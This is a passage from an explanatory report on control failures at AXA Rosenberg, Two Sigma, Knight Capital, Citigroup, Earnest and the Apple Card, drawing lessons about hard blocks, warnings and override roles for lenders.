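An employee discovered the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told staff to keep quiet, leave the error until the next version and not inform the global chief investment officer. He had created the model, controlled 21% of the firm and led the small group with full access to the code. The employee had the necessary expertise but lacked the standing to mount an effective challenge.

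A London team was already testing the model because clients had complained about their exposure to certain industries. As the team got closer to the cause, employees admitted the error in early September. The investment committee approved the correction later that month, but some members didn't know there was an error or that the change would fix it, so they couldn't properly judge what they were approving. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. The chief executive learned of the error in November, and clients learned of it in April 2010, after the SEC announced an examination.

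The firm's policy required staff to report any breakdown in risk controls that cost $25,000 or more. This breakdown affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firm agreed to repay them and to pay a $25 million penalty. The SEC concluded that the firm had misled clients about the model and that its research affiliate lacked adequate compliance procedures. Rosenberg agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the industry.

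The $217 million loss estimate in the SEC's order on Rosenberg covers every month in which the error affected a portfolio, including more than two years before anyone found it. The missing code check therefore accounts for the loss at least as much as the concealment does, although the SEC (2011) press release attributes the loss to the failure to tell clients until April 2010.

### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

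Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, combined forecasts from many models to decide what to buy and sell. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, who developed some of those models, secretly altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly made them effectively copy other models, told the firm that their forecasts were unique, and collected millions of dollars in performance pay.

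Even a good forecast can do damage if it is copied. If a firm gives ten models equal weight and one secretly copies another, the copied forecast has a weight of 20% instead of 10%, and the firm buys more of some shares than it intended. The SEC puts the harm to clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid.

Prosecutors have also charged Wu with fraud and money laundering. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes a further allegation that when the firm uncovered the scheme, he changed the models again to hide it. If so, he could still alter them when the firm already had reason to stop him.

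The allegations against Wu don't explain why one developer could change models that were managing clients' money. The SEC had already settled with Two Sigma itself in January 2025 over weaknesses in how it protected its models. The agency found that employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma paid a $90 million penalty in the settlement, which also covered an unrelated matter.

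The models changed after approval, so a signature on the original validation report would not have prevented this. A firm needs an automatic check that compares the live model with the approved version and stops the model from trading if they differ. A lender needs the same check for its drafting tool's instructions and thresholds, since an employee who wanted more approvals could quietly loosen them.

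### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The routine had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the routine.

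In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code that reused the switch for an old routine called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on that server. The routine kept sending orders because the counter that should have stopped it no longer worked. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

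The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) identifies several missed chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected the limit to the router. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

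Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

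Knight had a named executive accountable for these controls. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certification, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar mistake.

An earlier incident more closely resembles the problem with the equity memo. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk generated prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. It also had no way to test whether those systems were relying on stale data.

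### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered a figure in the field for number of units instead of the field for value, creating an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's software blocked part of the order and sent the remaining $196 billion to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European indices fell briefly.

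Most of the findings in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) concern Citigroup's controls, although the trader made the first mistake. The London desk had no block on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York did. London's limit on the value of each share in a basket was $2 billion, which Citigroup later reduced to $250 million.

The people monitoring the trading didn't catch the error either. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was on leave. Citigroup had arranged a handover that made colleagues nominally responsible for its monitoring, but they failed to react to 284 alerts, each about an order above the $25 million maximum.

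Citigroup had plenty of warning that its trading controls were weak. In May 2018, an exchange rejected two matching orders, one to buy and one to sell the same shares. Staff re-sent part of the buy order but didn't see the alert about the sell order in time, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The alert system hadn't linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by value. Over the next four years, supervisors and Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff repeatedly criticised its trading controls.

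An internal audit in June 2018 rated the control effectiveness of the business behind the 2022 order at 79%. The auditors had tested 19 controls and found four badly designed, so the rating was probably just the share that passed (15 of 19). A percentage like this leaves out controls that were never built. An auditor reviewing gates for credit memos should therefore first identify the errors that could reach a borrower and check what would stop each one, then test the existing gates.

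The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup £33.9 million for failures of care, risk management and control. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it another £27.8 million.

### Warnings and hard blocks

Citigroup's software used soft blocks, which were warnings a trader could dismiss to let an order continue, and hard blocks, which an individual trader could not override.

The basket set off 711 messages, 65 from hard blocks and 646 from soft ones. The software put them in a single pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. According to the FCA (2024) notice, the trader dismissed all the soft warnings without realising the mistake. Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, or 56% of it, while the soft warnings stopped none.

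Better design would have helped, since few people would read 711 lines before making a trade. But the order still went ahead after a second pop-up showed the basket's total value. A person who has just entered an order already believes it is right and is usually in a hurry, which makes them a poor judge of a warning about it.

A hard block can stop an error that nobody has noticed, but only if its limit is sensible. A $1 billion limit on the whole basket would have stopped the $444 billion order while still allowing one 17 times as large as the trader intended, so it would rarely have interfered with ordinary business. Hard blocks are most useful when sound and disastrous cases differ this much.

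Many errors in lending are harder to separate from good work, but narrowing what triggers a hard block often makes it practical. In a hypothetical example, a lender's software flags 100 memos a week for missing documents, and in four of them the document matters. If analysts can dismiss the flag and do so 90% of the time, they will usually catch none or one of the four. If each flag instead blocks the memo until a colleague spends ten minutes checking it, the lender may catch all four, but the checks take nearly 17 hours. If the lender blocks only memos that describe a trend without every year's tax return, and this flags 15 memos, including the same four, the checks take two and a half hours.

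Some blocks will be wrong, so someone must be able to lift them. That person needs to see the evidence and should not be the one whose work was blocked. AXA Rosenberg's investment committee was separate from the programmers, but members who didn't know about the error couldn't judge the correction. Rosenberg would have been an even worse choice because he had a reason to protect the model's reputation.

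In the loan case, a second analyst could lift the block on the memo. She would see which return is missing and which sentence depends on it, and she would have to write down why the memo can go ahead. The loan officer who wants to close the deal couldn't lift the block. In the equity case, a research manager could lift it after confirming that the newer filing doesn't affect the recommendation.

A $250,000 loan can usually wait until tomorrow for a second analyst, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute, and the orders continued even though its staff could see the position growing. A trading system therefore needs a limit that stops it automatically and an employee on duty who may switch it off without asking permission.

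Warnings are still useful when the answer depends on judgement, such as when an unusually high profit margin may have a good explanation. They work best when there are few of them and the most serious come first. If analysts dismiss a particular warning almost every time, the lender should check a sample of those memos, then either remove the warning or turn it into a narrower block.

### Earnest's models and refusal rules

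On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accused the student loan lender Earnest Operations of failing to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest used the models to decide who could borrow and on what terms (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). The company agreed to pay $2.5 million under an assurance of discontinuance, a settlement that takes the place of a court order, so the allegations remain unproven.

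The case also involved much simpler methods than AI. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process that included "knockout rules", which automatically refused certain applicants. The state alleged that one of these rules refused people because of their immigration status. The state also objected to manual underwriting, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*.

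A knockout rule is a hard block that decides an applicant's case. The blocks at Citigroup only stopped an order, and the trader could enter a correct one a minute later. An applicant refused by a knockout rule loses the loan, and a bad rule repeats the same harm across the applicants it covers. A lender that adds hard blocks should therefore design them to hold or refer a case. If a block must refuse the applicant, the lender should approve and test it as a credit policy.

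National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* reports the allegation that Earnest didn't properly oversee its models or override processes, or assess whether they discriminated. An override can correct a bad rule's refusal of a good applicant, but it can also reintroduce bias if nobody checks who benefits. If staff overturn 10% of refusals in one group and 4% in another, the lender needs to find out why, even when each override looks reasonable.

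The settlement requires Earnest to develop a detailed governance structure for its models and report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). These requirements may matter more than the payment, because someone at Earnest now has to show the state what the company has tested.

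### What New York did not find about the Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. He said that customer service staff had blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs issued the card and decided who got credit, but the card carried Apple's name. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

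The regulator looked for intentional discrimination and unequal outcomes in data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. According to the summary of its report in FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes, and the regulator found no violation of fair lending law. This case therefore doesn't belong among examples of biased AI, although people still sometimes cite it as one.

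The finding doesn't establish that every limit was right. If the system had set the wrong limit for 1% of applicants, at equal rates for women and men, about 4,000 people would have had wrong limits and the comparison by sex would not have revealed the errors. Even when the outcome is lawful, "the algorithm" is not an adequate answer to a customer. A lender needs an employee who can find out why an applicant got a particular limit and who has the authority to correct it.

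### Failed roles and gates compared

In the table, only the Earnest case clearly involves what an authority called AI. The SEC describes Two Sigma's models as algorithmic, and its case against the firm doesn't depend on whether they used machine learning. The errors at AXA Rosenberg and Knight were in ordinary code, and Citigroup's began when a person typed in the wrong field. None of these cases depended on text drafted by a language model.

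| Case | System | Role that failed | Gate that failed or was missing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Quantitative investment model | The model's creator hid the error, and some approvers didn't know what they were approving | Independent check of new code | $217 million repaid to clients, $27.5 million in penalties |
| Two Sigma | Algorithmic forecasting models | A developer allegedly altered live models, and the firm didn't supervise him properly | Comparison of live models with approved versions | $165 million repaid to clients, $90 million penalty |
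| Knight Capital | Order-routing software | Nobody checked the installation or had clear instructions to disconnect the router | Automatic limit on orders leaving the router | Over $460 million lost, $12 million penalty |
| Citigroup | Order entry and trading software | The trader dismissed the warnings, and monitoring teams missed alerts | Hard block on the basket's total value | £61.6 million in fines |
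| Earnest (alleged) | AI underwriting models and fixed refusal rules | The company didn't properly oversee models and overrides | Test for unequal outcomes | $2.5 million settlement |
| Apple Card | Credit card underwriting | No fair lending failure found | No fair lending failure found | None |

In all four investment cases, the firm had information that could have prevented or reduced the harm. An AXA Rosenberg employee had found the error, Two Sigma's staff knew about the weak protection, Knight's system had sent the emails, and Citigroup's New York desk already had the right block. The firms didn't act on the information because it reached people who lacked the power to act, or who had the power but didn't understand it. A firm therefore has to decide who must receive each kind of alert and what that person may stop.

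### The failures that never reach a regulator

These cases are good evidence of how controls fail, because investigators could reconstruct events step by step, but a lender can't use them to estimate how often controls fail. Regulators write orders about serious failures that they discover and choose to pursue, and they don't count the days when the same controls worked. Large trading losses also attract attention more easily than a wrong sentence in a memo for a $250,000 loan, which nobody might ever notice.

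Hindsight makes ignored warnings look more useful than they may have been. How useful the 97 emails at Knight were as a warning depends on how many similar emails staff received on ordinary mornings. If staff received hundreds every day and nothing ever went wrong, reading them all would have been a poor control, and Knight would have needed a separate alert for this fault.

Successful gates are even harder to study. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, but outsiders know this only because the rest got through. If London had used New York's hard block, the software would have rejected the whole basket, the trader would have corrected it, and regulators would have had no failed trade to investigate.
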